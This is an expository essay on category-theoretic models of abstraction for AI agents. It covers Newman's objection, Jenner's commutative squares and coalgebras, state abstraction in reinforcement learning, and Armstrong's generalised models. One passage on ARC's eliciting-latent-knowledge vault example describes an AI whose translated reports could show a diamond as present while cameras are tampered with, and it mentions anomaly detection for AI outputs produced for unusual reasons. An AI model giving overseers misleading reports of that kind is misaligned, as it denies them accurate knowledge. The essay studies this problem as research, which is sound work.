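Divisibility gives a smaller example. The divisors of 6 are 1, 2, 3 and 6, with arrows 6 → 2, 6 → 3, 6 → 1, 2 → 1 and 3 → 1, plus the identities. The Yoneda lemma holds here, and the arrows into 2 differ from the arrows into 3, since there is an arrow from 2 to 2 but none from 2 to 3. But if we erase the numbers, the arrows don't show which of the two middle objects is 2. The divisors of 10 also form a category of the same shape. The lemma fixes an object relative to the other objects in its category, but it doesn't determine what the whole category is about.

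### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928, before category theory existed. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that we know only the structure of the physical world outside our perceptions. We know the pattern of relations among physical things, but not what the things or relations are. Newman replied that such a claim is almost trivial, because we can always define relations that give a collection the required structure, as long as it has enough members.

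Four cups on a table can have the structure of the airline network described earlier. We name the cups after New York, Atlanta, Las Vegas and Los Angeles, and say that one cup "leads to" another whenever there is a flight between the corresponding airports. This relation has exactly the same structure as the flights. So if we know only that some relation among four unknown objects has this structure, we know nothing about them except that there are four. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

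The student who started the forum discussion would meet a similar problem in mathematics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Platonism* includes permutations among the difficulties about how mathematical terms can refer to objects. If we shuffle which objects the terms stand for and adjust the relations to match, every true statement stays true.

Newman's argument applies directly to the Poisson schema. We can pair charge densities one to one with non-negative mass densities, even though charges have two signs. Each density also comes from equally many potentials, because adding certain functions to a potential leaves its sources unchanged. We can therefore choose any one-to-one pairing of the densities, then pair the voltages that produce each charge density with the gravitational potentials that produce its partner. Every square commutes by construction, so in the category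 of sets and functions, electrostatics is naturally isomorphic to gravity, with both signs of charge and no negative mass. Our earlier argument ruled out only translations that multiply by a constant. This translation is physically meaningless, since it might pair a thundercloud's charge with the Moon's mass, but nothing in the schema excludes it.

Philosophers of physics have met the same difficulty when asking whether two theories are one theory in different words. They often form a category for each theory, with the situations the theory allows as objects and the symmetries between them as morphisms. Two theories are *categorically equivalent* if there are functors in both directions between their categories, and applying one and then the other takes each object to an isomorphic one. Any two theories that allow exactly three situations and have no symmetries except the identities are therefore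 equivalent, whatever the situations are. James Owen Weatherall, in *Why Not Categorical Equivalence?* (2018), argues that a category's structure alone probably does not capture the structure of a theory. His review *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018) discusses such formal tests alongside the idea that two theories are equivalent exactly when they have the same interpretation.

### Arrows for measurement and action

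A defender of the categorical approach can reply that the Poisson schema has too few arrows. If meaning depends on relations, one arrow carries very little of it, so we should add the relations that matter.

Adding one arrow to the schema, for the addition of two source densities, eliminates all the arbitrary pairings. A translation α must then preserve addition, so it sends zero to zero. Any charge density ρ and its opposite, −ρ, add up to zero, so α(ρ) + α(−ρ) = 0. Both terms are mass densities, which cannot be negative, so both must be zero. The translation therefore sends every charge density to empty space. This argument does not assume that α preserves multiplication by a constant.

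We can also add an arrow for a measurement, in this case force. The force on a small body is −q∇V if it has charge q in an electric potential V, and −m∇Φ if it has mass m in a gravitational potential Φ. In the version of gravity that allowed negative masses, where the rescalings worked, the translation multiplies the potential by k and the charge by c. It therefore multiplies the force by ck = −k²/(4πGε0), which is negative for every nonzero k, so it always turns repulsion into attraction. The Poisson schema could not show this because it had no arrow for force. If both theories must predict the same reading on the same force meter, then ck must equal 1, which requires k² = −4πGε0, and no real k satisfies this.

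Two one-kilogram balls a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons. Two charges of 8.6 × 10⁻¹¹ coulombs at the same distance repel each other with a force of the same size. An instrument would have to record the direction of the force as well as its strength to distinguish the two cases.

Adding arrows for actions separates the theories further. Grounding a charged metal ball with a wire removes its charge but not its mass. An arrow for grounding would therefore fit a schema for electrostatics but have no sensible counterpart in one for gravity. This part of the reply is attractive for agent foundations because an agent needs its model to guide actions as well as to describe the world.

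The literature on equivalent theories contains a similar remedy. *Hume's dictum as a guide to ontology* (2024) describes Weatherall's criterion, which requires two theories to be categorically equivalent through a functor that also preserves their empirical content. Critics found categorical equivalence too easy to satisfy. The paper proposes applying it twice, once to all the situations a theory can describe and once to those that obey its laws. For electrostatics, the wider category would include every pairing of a voltage with a charge density, and the narrower one only the pairs that satisfy the Poisson equation.

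These additions still leave work for the modeller. The force argument required both theories to give the same reading on one force meter. In categorical terms, the schema has an object Force, both functors send it to the same set of readings, and the translation must leave each reading unchanged. Without the last condition, the translation could multiply forces by ck and reverse their direction, and the square would commute again. The modeller has to impose this condition from their knowledge of the meter, because the category contains the set of readings but not the fact that they come from a particular instrument.

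We could add another arrow to represent how the meter works, but the same question would arise about that arrow. A computer simulation of two masses could satisfy every equation in the enlarged schema, with numbers in memory in place of masses and forces. Because we are free to relabel, one machine can also have many consistent readings. Databases handle this by including columns of ordinary text and numbers. Employees' internal identifiers are arbitrary, but the name column contains "Alice", and the staff know who Alice is. An embedded agent's sensors and motors have to connect its model to the world, as surveying connects a street map to the streets.

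The modeller must also decide which arrows to include. A comment on *The Missing Math of Map-Making* compares a map to a homomorphism, a function that preserves structure but may merge different elements. The maker of a topographical map doesn't claim that it represents everything in the territory, so we should judge it only by the structure the mapmaker claims it preserves. This is reasonable if the mapmaker specifies that structure in advance. Otherwise, anyone who wants gravity and electrostatics to match can leave out the arrow for force, just as Wentworth feared that someone could choose the queries to suit the map.

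## A ball-catching robot: abstractions that preserve prediction

Anyone who builds a world-model for an agent has to decide which structure the model will preserve. If the agent plans ahead, prediction is an obvious candidate. Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, developed this idea in *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* (2022), using the example of a robot that has to catch a ball. The robot watches through a camera and needs a set of variables to track. Tracking every pixel would be too much, while the colour of the sky wouldn't help it catch the ball. Jenner described the ideas as early-stage and warned that half of them might be wrong.

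### What the robot should track

Suppose the robot's model records only whether the robot has caught the ball. This is the outcome that matters, but it is a poor basis for prediction because "not caught" covers both a ball about to land in the robot's hand and one flying away from it.

Adding the ball's height is not enough to predict its next height. If two balls are 2 metres up, one rising and the other falling at 3 metres per second, a tenth of a second later they are at about 2.25 and 1.65 metres. Tracking position and velocity on the camera image works better but leaves out distance, which matters because gravity accelerates a ball 2 metres away across the image five times as much as one 10 metres away. If the robot tracks position and velocity in three dimensions, and there is no air resistance, it can calculate the next value of everything it tracks.

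Let f take each state of the world to the state one time step later, and let p take each state of the world to the corresponding state of the robot's model. Jenner calls the model good if there is a function g on model states such that, at least approximately,

p(f(w)) = g(p(w)) for every world state w.

This is the same condition as in the pot of water example, with the passage of time in place of stirring and g in place of the macroscopic operation. To the extent that the equation holds, plans that work in the model also work in the world.

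Jenner adds the idea of using this condition to test which variables an agent should have in its ontology. The robot needs to predict only the next state of its own model, so it loses nothing by ignoring the clouds.

Jenner's p maps the world to the camera image, then the image to the model. A single image does not show velocity, so the robot must also remember earlier images. For an embedded agent, this memory is part of the world state w, so p can use it, but the post does not discuss this.

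### Why computers keep the leading digits

The operation to predict need not be the passage of time. A computer has finite memory, so it usually stores a real number as its leading digits and an exponent that gives the number's size. Jenner asks why it would be worse to store, say, the 1,000th to 1,010th digits after the decimal point instead.

It would be almost as good for addition. For example, a smaller version could keep only the hundredths digit. The numbers 0.12 and 1.12 would then look the same, and adding 0.13 to each gives 0.25 and 1.25, which would also look the same. Later digits can cause a carry, but usually don't.

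Multiplication is different because digits in the middle of a product depend on digits all over the two factors. For example, multiplying 0.12 and 1.12 by 0.13 gives 0.0156 and 0.1456, whose hundredths digits are 1 and 4. The leading digits stay accurate because small relative errors in the factors produce only a small relative error in the product. If the stored factors are x(1 + a) and y(1 + b), their product is xy(1 + a + b + ab), so two errors of 0.1% produce an error of about 0.2%.

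Addition explains the exponent. The numbers 3 and 30 have the same leading digit, but adding 2 gives 5 and 32.

Jenner suggests from this that people care more about the leading digits of most quantities than about the thousandth decimal place partly because multiplication is so common in our universe. The need to compare quantities may be a simpler explanation. An animal choosing the larger of two piles of food needs the leading digits and the exponent even if nothing in its life involves multiplication.

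Floating-point numbers also show why "approximately" needs a definition. A computer that keeps three significant digits stores 1.004 and −1.001 as 1.00 and −1.00, so their sum is 0 instead of 0.003. The error is tiny in absolute terms but is 100% of the correct answer. Jenner left approximate commuting undefined, but he thought a definition would need a distance between model states and a probability distribution over world states.

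### Drawing balls from an urn

An urn holds five blue, five red and five green balls, and someone draws them one at a time without putting any back. No model can predict the next colour with certainty, so a good model gives the right probabilities for its own next state. Suppose a model tracks only the product of the numbers of blue and red balls drawn. A product of 4 can arise in several ways.

| Drawn so far | Balls left | Chance that the product stays at 4 | Other possible products |
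|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blue, 1 red | 10 | 5/10 | 5 (chance 1/10), 8 (chance 4/10) |
| 2 blue, 2 red | 11 | 5/11 | 6 (chance 6/11) |
| 2 blue, 2 red, 1 green | 10 | 4/10 | 6 (chance 6/10) |

The product alone therefore does not determine the chances for the next product. Adding the number of draws to the product does not help, since the first and last rows both describe five draws. Keeping the blue count, the red count and the number of draws works. The model does not need to record which count belongs to which colour, because the urn starts with as many blue balls as red ones.

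Jenner lists the number of blue balls drawn as a good model by itself, but predicting the next draw also requires the number of draws so far. The chance that the next ball is blue is 4/14 after one blue ball in one draw, but 4/10 after one blue ball in five draws.

### Algebras and coalgebras

The examples need slightly different diagrams. For the robot, both vertical arrows are the same function p. Addition takes a pair of numbers to a single number, so the left arrow applies p to each number in the pair. For the urn, the right arrow converts probabilities over full states into probabilities over summaries. *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras* (Jenner, 2023) gives a general rule for finding the second vertical arrow.

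The rule uses an *endofunctor*, which is a functor F from a category to itself. All of Jenner's examples use the category of sets and functions. A *coalgebra* of F is a function c : X → F(X), and an *algebra* of F is a function a : F(X) → X. A time step is a coalgebra of the identity functor, while addition is an algebra of the functor that takes X to the set of pairs X × X. A morphism from a coalgebra c on X to a coalgebra d on Y is a function p that makes this square commute:

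```
            c
     X ----------> F(X)
     |              |
   p |              | F(p)
     v              v
     Y ----------> F(Y)
            d
```

For algebras, the horizontal arrows run from F(X) to X and from F(Y) to Y. In both cases, the detailed system is c or a, the abstraction is p, and applying F to p gives the other vertical arrow. Different choices of F give different kinds of system.

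| F(X) contains | A coalgebra describes | F(p) |
|---|---|---|
| the elements of X | a deterministic system | applies p |
| the subsets of X | a system with several possible next states | applies p to each member |
| the probability distributions on X | a random system | adds up the chances of states with the same summary |
| a distribution on X for each action | a random system that an agent can influence | does the same for each action |
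| a fixed set of labels | a classifier, such as one that labels images | leaves the label unchanged |

For the urn, F(p) turns a distribution over the next full state into a distribution over the next product. No d makes the square commute, because d would have to send 4 to three different distributions, one for each row of the urn table.

One of Jenner's examples does not restrict the abstraction p. An optimiser takes any loss function on X, which assigns a number to each option, and returns one option. A loss function on the summaries in Y gives a loss function on X if we give each option the loss of its summary, so the functor reverses the direction of arrows. For any p, we can define an optimiser on Y that converts its loss function to one on X, runs the original optimiser and summarises the answer. The resulting diagram commutes even if p keeps only the thousandth digit of a number.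 So the diagram does not impose the requirement Jenner reads into it, that p keep enough information to pick the right summary for every loss function.

### The debt to bisimulation

Jenner says the idea is "very, very far from new" and attributes the use of coalgebras to research on *bisimulation* in computer science. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same output and every step from either one can be matched by a step with the same label from the other, so that the resulting states are also bisimilar.

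Two vending machines each take a coin and serve tea or coffee. On the first, the customer chooses after paying. The second picks a drink at random as the coin goes in. Both can produce the sequences "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee", but they are not bisimilar, because after the coin the first machine can still serve either drink, while the second can serve only the one it picked. An agent that wanted tea would plan badly if it treated the machines as the same.

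The coalgebra square guarantees that states with the same summary are bisimilar. When a state has several possible next states, the square requires the set of their summaries to depend only on the current summary. So if s and t have the same summary, every next state of s has the same summary as some next state of t, and vice versa.

Jenner says his post mainly adds examples and some reframing to this work. A commenter on the 2022 post reported publishing the same diagram in a 1991 paper about systems that engineers can divide into modules in more than one way.

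### The empty model

The useless one-state model that passed the test for the pot of water also passes it for random systems and systems with actions, and so does the full description of the world.

Jenner fixes this by requiring the model to represent the agent's objective. If u(w) is the utility of world state w, some function on model states must map p(w) to u(w). The ball-catching robot must be able to tell from its model whether it has caught the ball, which excludes the empty model. To exclude the full description as well, Jenner asks for the smallest model that meets the requirements. He calls one model more fine-grained than another if the second is a function of the first. Many pairs of models cannot be compared this way, so in 2022 he did not know when a unique smallest model exists.

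An update to *Research agenda* (2023), his next post on the subject, reports that for computations it always does. For a deterministic world the proof is short. Let the model state be the whole sequence of present and future utilities:

p(w) = (u(w), u(f(w)), u(f(f(w))), ...).

The sequence of utilities passes both tests. Dropping its first entry gives the next model state, so the square commutes, and the first entry is the current utility. With any other model that passes both tests, we can repeatedly predict the next model state and read off the utility each time. This gives us the whole sequence, so the other model contains at least as much information.

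A theorem supports the categorical version here. It concerns the functor that takes X to the set of pairs of a utility and an element of X. The sequences form a coalgebra of this functor, and every other coalgebra has exactly one morphism to the sequences. This is a universal property, like the one that makes the least common multiple a product.

The smallest model is not much use to the robot. If the robot stands still and a caught ball stays caught, the sequence is determined by the time until the catch, or "never". This model is smaller than position and velocity, but the robot must predict the ball's flight to compute that time from what the camera shows. If the robot can act, the smallest model lists which sequences of actions lead to a catch, so computing p already requires all the planning. Jenner's order compares how much information models contain and ignores the work of computing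 them, as Wentworth's early definition did with encrypted summaries.

### Wentworth's stricter diagram

Wentworth's abstractions have to predict the world itself. As Jenner understands them, the arrow on the right of the square points upwards, from the next model state to the next world state. This gives f = p ; m ; r, where m predicts the next model state and r recovers the next world state from it. Jenner's reading agrees with *Public Static*, where the high-level model has to answer queries about the underlying system.

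Any abstraction that passes the stricter test also passes the weaker one. If f = p ; m ; r, then f ; p = p ; (m ; r ; p), so the bracketed arrow predicts the next model state from the current one. The converse fails. The ball's current position and velocity predict its next position and velocity, but not the path of a bird that flies past. The empty model also passes the weaker test, but it fails the stricter one unless every world state has the same next state.

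Jenner argues that the stricter test need not force the model to contain everything, because noise often wipes out most of the information over a long distance in space or along a chain of causes. For example, after we shuffle a deck of cards thoroughly, every order is equally likely, so a list of the cards in the deck predicts the new order as well as the old order would. If we instead cut the deck at a known place, we need the old order to predict the new one.

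With the stricter diagram, a researcher can look for the smallest abstraction without naming an objective. That suits Wentworth's search for natural abstractions, which many different agents would share. Jenner replied that an agent whose model represents its objective and predicts itself gains nothing from predicting the rest of the world. If natural abstractions exist, he argued, the stricter diagram should follow from the weaker one for many plausible objectives. He had no proof and listed the relation between the two diagrams as an open question.

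### Translating an AI's ontology

Part of Jenner's motivation was the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls eliciting latent knowledge. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and a machine-learning system that predicts what the cameras will see. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay in the vault or someone will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to.

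In Jenner's terms, the AI and the human each have a map from the same world to their own ontology, and the owner needs a translation from the AI's ontology to the human's. Jenner tried several diagrams to define the right translation.

The simplest requires that going from the world to the AI's model and then translating gives the human's model. But this reproduces the human's mistakes. If thieves feed a recording to the cameras, the human believes the diamond is there, so it is there in the translated model too.

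Another diagram, close to an earlier proposal by Scott Viteri, leaves out the world and includes only the two models. It requires that translating the AI's state into the human's model and then predicting as the human gives the same result as predicting as the AI and then translating. Jenner objects that the translation could describe an imaginary world that is easy for humans to predict. For example, it could turn every state of the AI's model into "the diamond is in the vault and nothing is happening", which a human expects to continue. The square then commutes for the same reason as it does for the empty model.

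In his last diagram, Jenner adds the world back and chooses the translation that helps humans make good predictions about it. He noticed only after drawing the diagram that it was essentially an existing proposal called imitative generalisation. Good predictions may still not be enough in the vault example, because a translation that reports a diamond whenever the cameras will show one lets the owner predict the footage perfectly, whether or not the diamond is there.

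Jenner did not find a correct translation and doubted that simple extensions of his framework would produce one, because "some important structure is still missing". One possible reason, based on Newman's objection, is that many translations can satisfy the same pattern of arrows without having the right meaning.

### Does the proposal need category theory?

Jenner raised this doubt himself. All his examples are sets and functions, and general statements are awkward to prove because everything needs one version for algebras and another for coalgebras. He mentions a further generalisation that covers both but questions whether more abstraction is a good idea.

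He also largely accepts an objection based on equivalence relations. Two functions that group the world states in the same way contain the same information, even if they name the groups differently, so it might be better to define an abstraction as a way of grouping states. For deterministic systems, the condition on microstates from the pot of water is then equivalent to the condition the square expresses. The functor adds a convenient, uniform way to write the condition for random systems, actions and pairs of numbers, though we could also write each condition by hand.

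Jenner thinks a good abstraction that no such square can describe would be a more serious problem. *Research agenda* looks for test cases in computations, with neural networks as the main target. A computation has a set of memory states, a function that carries out one step, a rule for when to stop, and functions that read the input and produce the output. An abstraction groups memory states so that the square for the step function commutes. Jenner hoped such abstractions would help automate the study of how neural networks work. The agenda has no theorems or experiments.

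One of its examples is a circuit that checks whether all its inputs are 1, using only AND gates. The abstraction is the AND of all the values that no gate has used yet. If the inputs are 1, 1, 0 and 1, this AND starts at 0 and stays 0 whichever order the gates run in, so the abstract step does nothing. If the circuit contains a NOT gate, the AND can change when that gate runs, and then the square does not commute.

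Jenner intends this to capture how the circuit works, whatever the shape of its tree of gates. But for a tree of AND gates, the abstraction always equals the final output. Every computation has an abstraction that runs the remaining steps and keeps the output, and its square always commutes. A circuit that computes the same function with OR and NOT gates therefore has a valid abstraction to the same final value. The circuits differ in how one calculates the abstraction, which the square does not record.

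The agenda also acknowledges that the diagram matches each detailed step with one abstract step, although a Turing machine that simulates another usually takes many steps for each simulated one. A reader suggested letting one abstract step match a sequence of detailed steps. That left unclear where to map the states in the middle of a sequence, and Jenner preferred to specify separately which moments count as abstract steps.

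Another commenter thought that exact diagrams were the wrong place to start because abstractions almost always leak, meaning that details they leave out affect the result. The commenter estimated a 20% chance that a safety result requiring commuting diagrams would be useful. Jenner agreed about the leaks but expected insights from the exact case to carry over. By April 2024 his work had become more empirical. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* proposes building benchmarks and methods for detecting when an AI produces an output for unusual reasons, instead of first seeking a principled definition of "reasons".

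### State abstraction in reinforcement learning

The coalgebra definition has since appeared in machine learning, without reference to Jenner. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to systems that learn to act from rewards. They treat the environment as a coalgebra that gives each state an observation and, for each action, a distribution over next states. A morphism p must satisfy two equations:

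- the abstract chance of moving from p(x) to y under an action equals the total chance of moving from x to states with summary y;
- p(x) has the same observation as x.

The observation can include the reward, so the second equation serves the same purpose as Jenner's objective. The empty model does not satisfy that equation unless the observation is the same in every state.

Zhang and colleagues prove that these morphisms are exactly the "model-irrelevance abstractions" that reinforcement learning researchers defined in 2006. They also prove that grouping states gives a morphism exactly when the grouping is a bisimulation. The two definitions therefore agree, which answers Jenner's question about equivalence relations for such systems.

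Their main theorems concern properties that one can check one step at a time. For example, a robot moves along a corridor of ten cells, with stairs at cell 10. Thirty ceiling lights flicker at random whatever the robot does, so the system has 10 × 2³⁰ states, or about 11 billion. The robot observes its cell, steps right in cells 1 to 4 and stays put in cell 5. The set of cells 1 to 5 passes a one-step safety test because it excludes the stairs and a robot in the set is still in it after one step.

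One theorem is that any property that passes such a test on the detailed system also passes it on the abstract one, where an abstract state has the property if at least one of its detailed states does. Another is that if every abstract state has a detailed counterpart, we can verify an abstract property by testing it on the detailed system. For safety, we can also verify the detailed system by testing the abstract one, which is more useful. Because the next cell depends only on the current cell, checking five abstract states proves that the robot is safe in more than 5 billion detailed ones.

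A further theorem links yes-or-no definitions with numerical ones. It gives conditions under which one step of the numerical definition yields zero exactly where one step of the yes-or-no definition yields "true". For example, a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if each of them is zero. The theorem generalises a known link between bisimulation and numerical distances between states.

Zhang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning researchers keep proving such results from scratch for each new variant, often with the same proof. Proving them once is a better reason to use category theory than restating a definition from 2006. However, the paper contains no new algorithm or experiments, and it covers only squares that commute exactly, leaving approximate ones to future work.

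Exact morphisms can also keep more information than an agent needs. Suppose a reward one step away counts half as much as one now. A state that gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later has the same value as a state that gives 2 at the next step and nothing before or after. An agent interested only in value could merge them, but an exact morphism cannot, because their present rewards differ.

Merging a corridor with its mirror image requires exchanging "left" and "right", but a coalgebra morphism leaves the actions unchanged. The paper handles the exchange separately with a natural transformation, which converts one type of system into another before any states are merged. It also uses a natural transformation to combine an environment with a fixed rule for choosing actions.

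An agent with memory is harder to describe because its observations change its memory, its memory determines its actions, and its actions change what it observes next. Zhang and colleagues note that their construction for recording past observations runs in only one direction and does not capture this loop. They leave a full categorical treatment to future work, so the theorems do not yet cover a robot whose model of the ball is part of the system under study.

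## Gas laws and atoms: Armstrong's category of generalised models

Jenner's squares test a smaller model against a detailed description of the world, which an embedded agent never has. The agent has one imperfect model and moves to another when it learns more, as physicists did when they left Newton's mechanics for relativity. Its goals still use the concepts of the old model, which may have no clear counterpart in the new one. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls this *model splintering*. In 2021 he built a category to study it, with imperfect models as objects and connections between them as morphisms.

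### When concepts come apart

The ideal gas law relates pressure, volume, temperature and amount, and treats all gases alike. The more accurate van der Waals equation also accounts for the volume of the molecules, which differs from gas to gas. A litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure, which is a single situation in the ideal gas model, therefore becomes several in the van der Waals model, such as a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen.

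In physics, an old concept usually has one obvious successor. Armstrong mentions temperature as an exception in the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. The everyday idea of a hot day leads both to temperature as physicists define it and to the study of how heat feels.

Goals splinter too. Armstrong borrows an example about a factory robot that separates "rubes", which are red, smooth, dark cubes, from "bleggs", which are blue, furred eggs that glow. Suppose the robot's reward is the number of red objects it finds, because colour is the only feature in its first model. Its next model adds shape, texture and glow. The old reward could now become any weighted sum

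α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark, with α + β + γ + δ = 1.

Every such sum gives 1 for a rube and 0 for a blegg, so all of them agree with the old reward. Armstrong's slides *“Generalised” models* (2021) then introduce a red, dark, furred egg. The sum gives it α + δ, which is 1 if the reward was about colour and 0 if it was about shape. The robot's observations so far do not determine which it was.

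An ideal learner such as AIXI would not treat a change of physics as unusual, because it only shifts probability from some programs to others. Armstrong wanted a formalism for studying the transition itself. His first attempt, *Technical model refinement formalism* (2020), aimed to describe moves between imperfect models directly, and the category of generalised models mostly replaced it.

### Features, environments and probabilities

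*Generalised models as a category* (2021) defines a *generalised model* as a triple M = (F, E, Q):

- F is a set of features, each with a name and a set of possible values, such as "room temperature" with the positive numbers;
- E is the set of environments, meaning the combinations of feature values that the model covers;
- Q is a partial probability distribution on E, which may leave some sets without a probability and need not add up to 1.

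A feature may also have no value, like the temperature of a room that does not exist, or several values at once. A possible world is therefore any set of feature values, and E is a chosen subset of the possible worlds.

One of Armstrong's examples is a gas whose pressure and volume are whole numbers from 1 to 4 and whose temperature is a whole number from 1 to 16. Its gas law is that temperature equals pressure times volume. The 24 feature values give 2²⁴ possible worlds, about 16.8 million. Q assigns probability 1/16 to each of the sixteen worlds that obey the law and zero to the rest. The model predicts by conditional probability. If the temperature is 4 and the pressure is 2, the volume is certainly 2. If we know only that the temperature is 4, the volume is 1, 2 or 4, with probability 1/3 each.

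The triple does not include the equation, so two theories that always make the same predictions about the same features are the same generalised model. Features can refer to different times, so Q can cover forecasts as well as laws like this one.

### Relations that carry probability

A morphism from M₀ = (F₀, E₀, Q₀) to M₁ = (F₁, E₁, Q₁) is a relation r between environments, in other words a list of which environments in E₀ go with which in E₁. For a set A of environments in E₀, let r(A) contain everything in E₁ that goes with at least one member of A, and define r⁻¹(B) the same way in the other direction. The relation is a morphism if, for every A and B,

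Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A)) and Q₁(B) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(B)),

where an inequality also counts as satisfied if both its sides are undefined. Armstrong pictures probability flowing along the connections. Whatever flows out of A must arrive in r(A), which may receive probability from elsewhere too.

Composition takes one line. If r goes from M₀ to M₁ and s from M₁ to M₂, then

Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A)) ≤ Q₂(s(r(A))),

and the same chain in reverse gives the other inequality. The identity morphism relates each environment to itself.

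For example, a detailed model might have four equally likely arrangements of atoms, two cold and two hot, while a gas model has only the states "cold" and "hot", each with probability 0.5. Relating each arrangement to its temperature gives a morphism. A single cold arrangement has probability 0.25, which is less than the 0.5 of "cold", and "cold" has exactly the combined probability of its two arrangements. If the gas model gave "cold" a probability of 0.6, the second inequality would fail, because the two cold arrangements have a total probability of only 0.5. For groupings of this kind, each coarse state must have exactly the total probability of the detailed states it covers, so all the coarse model's predictions agree with those of the detailed model.

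The inequalities have to hold for sets of environments, not just for single ones. A later post in Armstrong's series restates them for single worlds, but composing two relations that satisfy this version can give one that doesn't. For example, suppose the first model has states u and v with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and the second and third models each have three states with probability 1/3. The first relation links u to the first two states of the second model and v to the third. The second relation links those first two states to a single state x of the third model, and the remaining state to the third model's other two states. Every single state satisfies both inequalities under each relation. But the composite relates u only to x, which violates the inequality because u has probability 2/3 and x has only 1/3.

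### One reality behind two models

Armstrong proved that every morphism has an *underlying model*, which uses the features of both models. Its distribution Q_r gives a probability to each related pair of worlds. Adding up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain a given world gives that world's probability in its own model. In his words, the two models are "different, consistent, facets" of one underlying reality. For the atoms and the gas, each pair consists of an arrangement and its temperature, and has probability 0.25.

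The proof starts by sending all the probability of each world in M₀ along one of its connections. Some worlds in M₁ may receive too much and others too little. Armstrong then moves a little probability along a chain of connections from an overfull world to an underfull one. Such a chain always exists because the worlds reachable from the overfull one receive all the probability of the worlds that feed them, and by the first inequality they together have room for it. If one of them is overfull, another must therefore be underfull. Each move reduces the error, so the arrangement with the smallest error has no error. The argument needs no category theory, and Volker Strassen had proved a more general theorem of this kind in 1965.

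The relation between two models does not always determine a unique underlying model. Suppose one model of a sealed box records whether the gas is hot or cold, another records whether its pressure is high or low, and each of these four states has probability 0.5. If the relation allows every combination of temperature and pressure, then in the underlying model hot gas could always have high pressure, hot gas could never have high pressure, or temperature and pressure could be independent.

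If two models have the same total probability, a relation that connects everything to everything satisfies both inequalities. So there is a morphism from a model of gases to a model of the stock market, much as every category has a functor to the category with one object and one morphism. The inequalities also don't depend on feature names, so a model of a fair coin is isomorphic to the hot-and-cold model. Armstrong also defined "feature-split" relations, which relate one group of features at a time, but these can still match heads with hot.

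### How far is the gas law from the atoms?

Armstrong first presented the gas law and bouncing atoms as an example of two models joined by a morphism. He withdrew the example in July 2021, in *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, explaining that the gas law is only an approximation that ignores, among other things, the mass of the molecules, so no morphism of the original kind connects the two models. This is true of relations that match each arrangement of atoms with its own pressure, volume and temperature, but the relation that connects everything to everything is still a morphism between them.

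His remedy is a number L(r), the smallest total change to the two distributions that would turn r into a morphism. If the gas model gives "cold" 0.6 and "hot" 0.4 while the atoms give 0.5 each, we can move both gas probabilities by 0.1, so L is 0.2. Armstrong also shows that we can split this correction between the models. For any α between 0 and 1, there is an underlying model that differs from the first model by αL and from the second by (1 − α)L. Setting α to 0 treats the atoms as correct and the gas law as the approximation. The theorem requires every world with positive probability to have at least one such partner in the other model, and under the same condition L(r ; s) is at most L(r) + L(s). This improves on squares that either commute or fail, because it limits the error when we join two approximate abstractions.

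Armstrong suggests using L to measure the severity of an *ontology crisis*, in which an agent must replace the concepts in its world-model. A low value can mean that the old and new models make similar predictions, or that the situations where they differ are rare. But L depends heavily on the relation. Suppose each arrangement of atoms has a pressure within 1% of the gas law's value, though never exactly equal to it, and the two models give the same volume and temperature. If the relation requires equal pressures, L is 2, the largest value possible for two probability distributions, and it would still be 2 if the errors were 50%. If the relation allows any pressure within 1%, both inequalities hold exactly and L is 0.

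Rounding air fares failed because it sorts prices into groups. The looser relation "within 1%" does not, and composing two such relations gives one that is within about 2%. Relations can therefore handle approximation in a way that functions cannot, provided the modeller states the tolerance.

L also doesn't measure how much the concepts have changed. To capture this, Armstrong suggested measuring how much information a model's features share, which is about 3.08 bits in the tiny gas. Listing temperature a second time under another name doubles this to about 6.16 bits, although the duplicate adds no information about gases.

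### Why a Bayesian update fails

The most common change to a model is learning that some possibility is false. *Generalised models as a category* gives this as its first example of a morphism. The relation pairs each environment that survives the update with itself and omits the rest. Let a and b have probability 0.5 each, and suppose we learn that a is true. The update is not a morphism, because {b} has probability 0.5 but is related to nothing, so the first inequality would require 0.5 ≤ 0. Rescaling the probability of a to 1 violates the second inequality as well, since it then requires 1 ≤ 0.5.

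After rescaling, one other relation, which connects both a and b to a, does pass. But it describes an agent that has stopped distinguishing a from b, whereas ours has learned that b is false.

Armstrong's slides from May 2021 still list the update as a simple example. Two months later, he wrote in his post on imperfect morphisms that an update meets none of the consistency conditions discussed there. The table lists these conditions. A state is "possible" if it has positive probability.

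| Condition | Requirement | Grouping four states into two | Keeping only a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-relational | each possible state in M₀ has a possible partner | yes | no |
| Q-functional | each possible state in M₀ has exactly one | yes | no |
| Q-birelational | each possible state in either model has one or more | yes | no |
| Q-preserving | the two original inequalities | yes | no |
| Q-isomorphic | Q-preserving, with exactly one partner each way | no | no |

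Armstrong fixed this by reversing the arrow. The updated model sits inside the original one, and relations that are Q-functional and one-to-one in this reversed direction compose, so updates have their own category, separate from the one with groupings.

Another option keeps groupings and updates in the same category. Without rescaling, the update satisfies the second inequality, since a has probability 0.5 before and after. Armstrong had already named relations that need to satisfy only this inequality "right-morphisms", and the one-line proof shows that they compose. But right-morphisms also include a change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.1, which is a fifty-fifty belief once we ignore the scale. That would be the correct response to evidence nine times as likely under b as under a, but the category does not record whether the agent had such evidence. These morphisms therefore let an agent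 adopt any new probabilities, as long as it does not assign positive probability to a possibility it has excluded.

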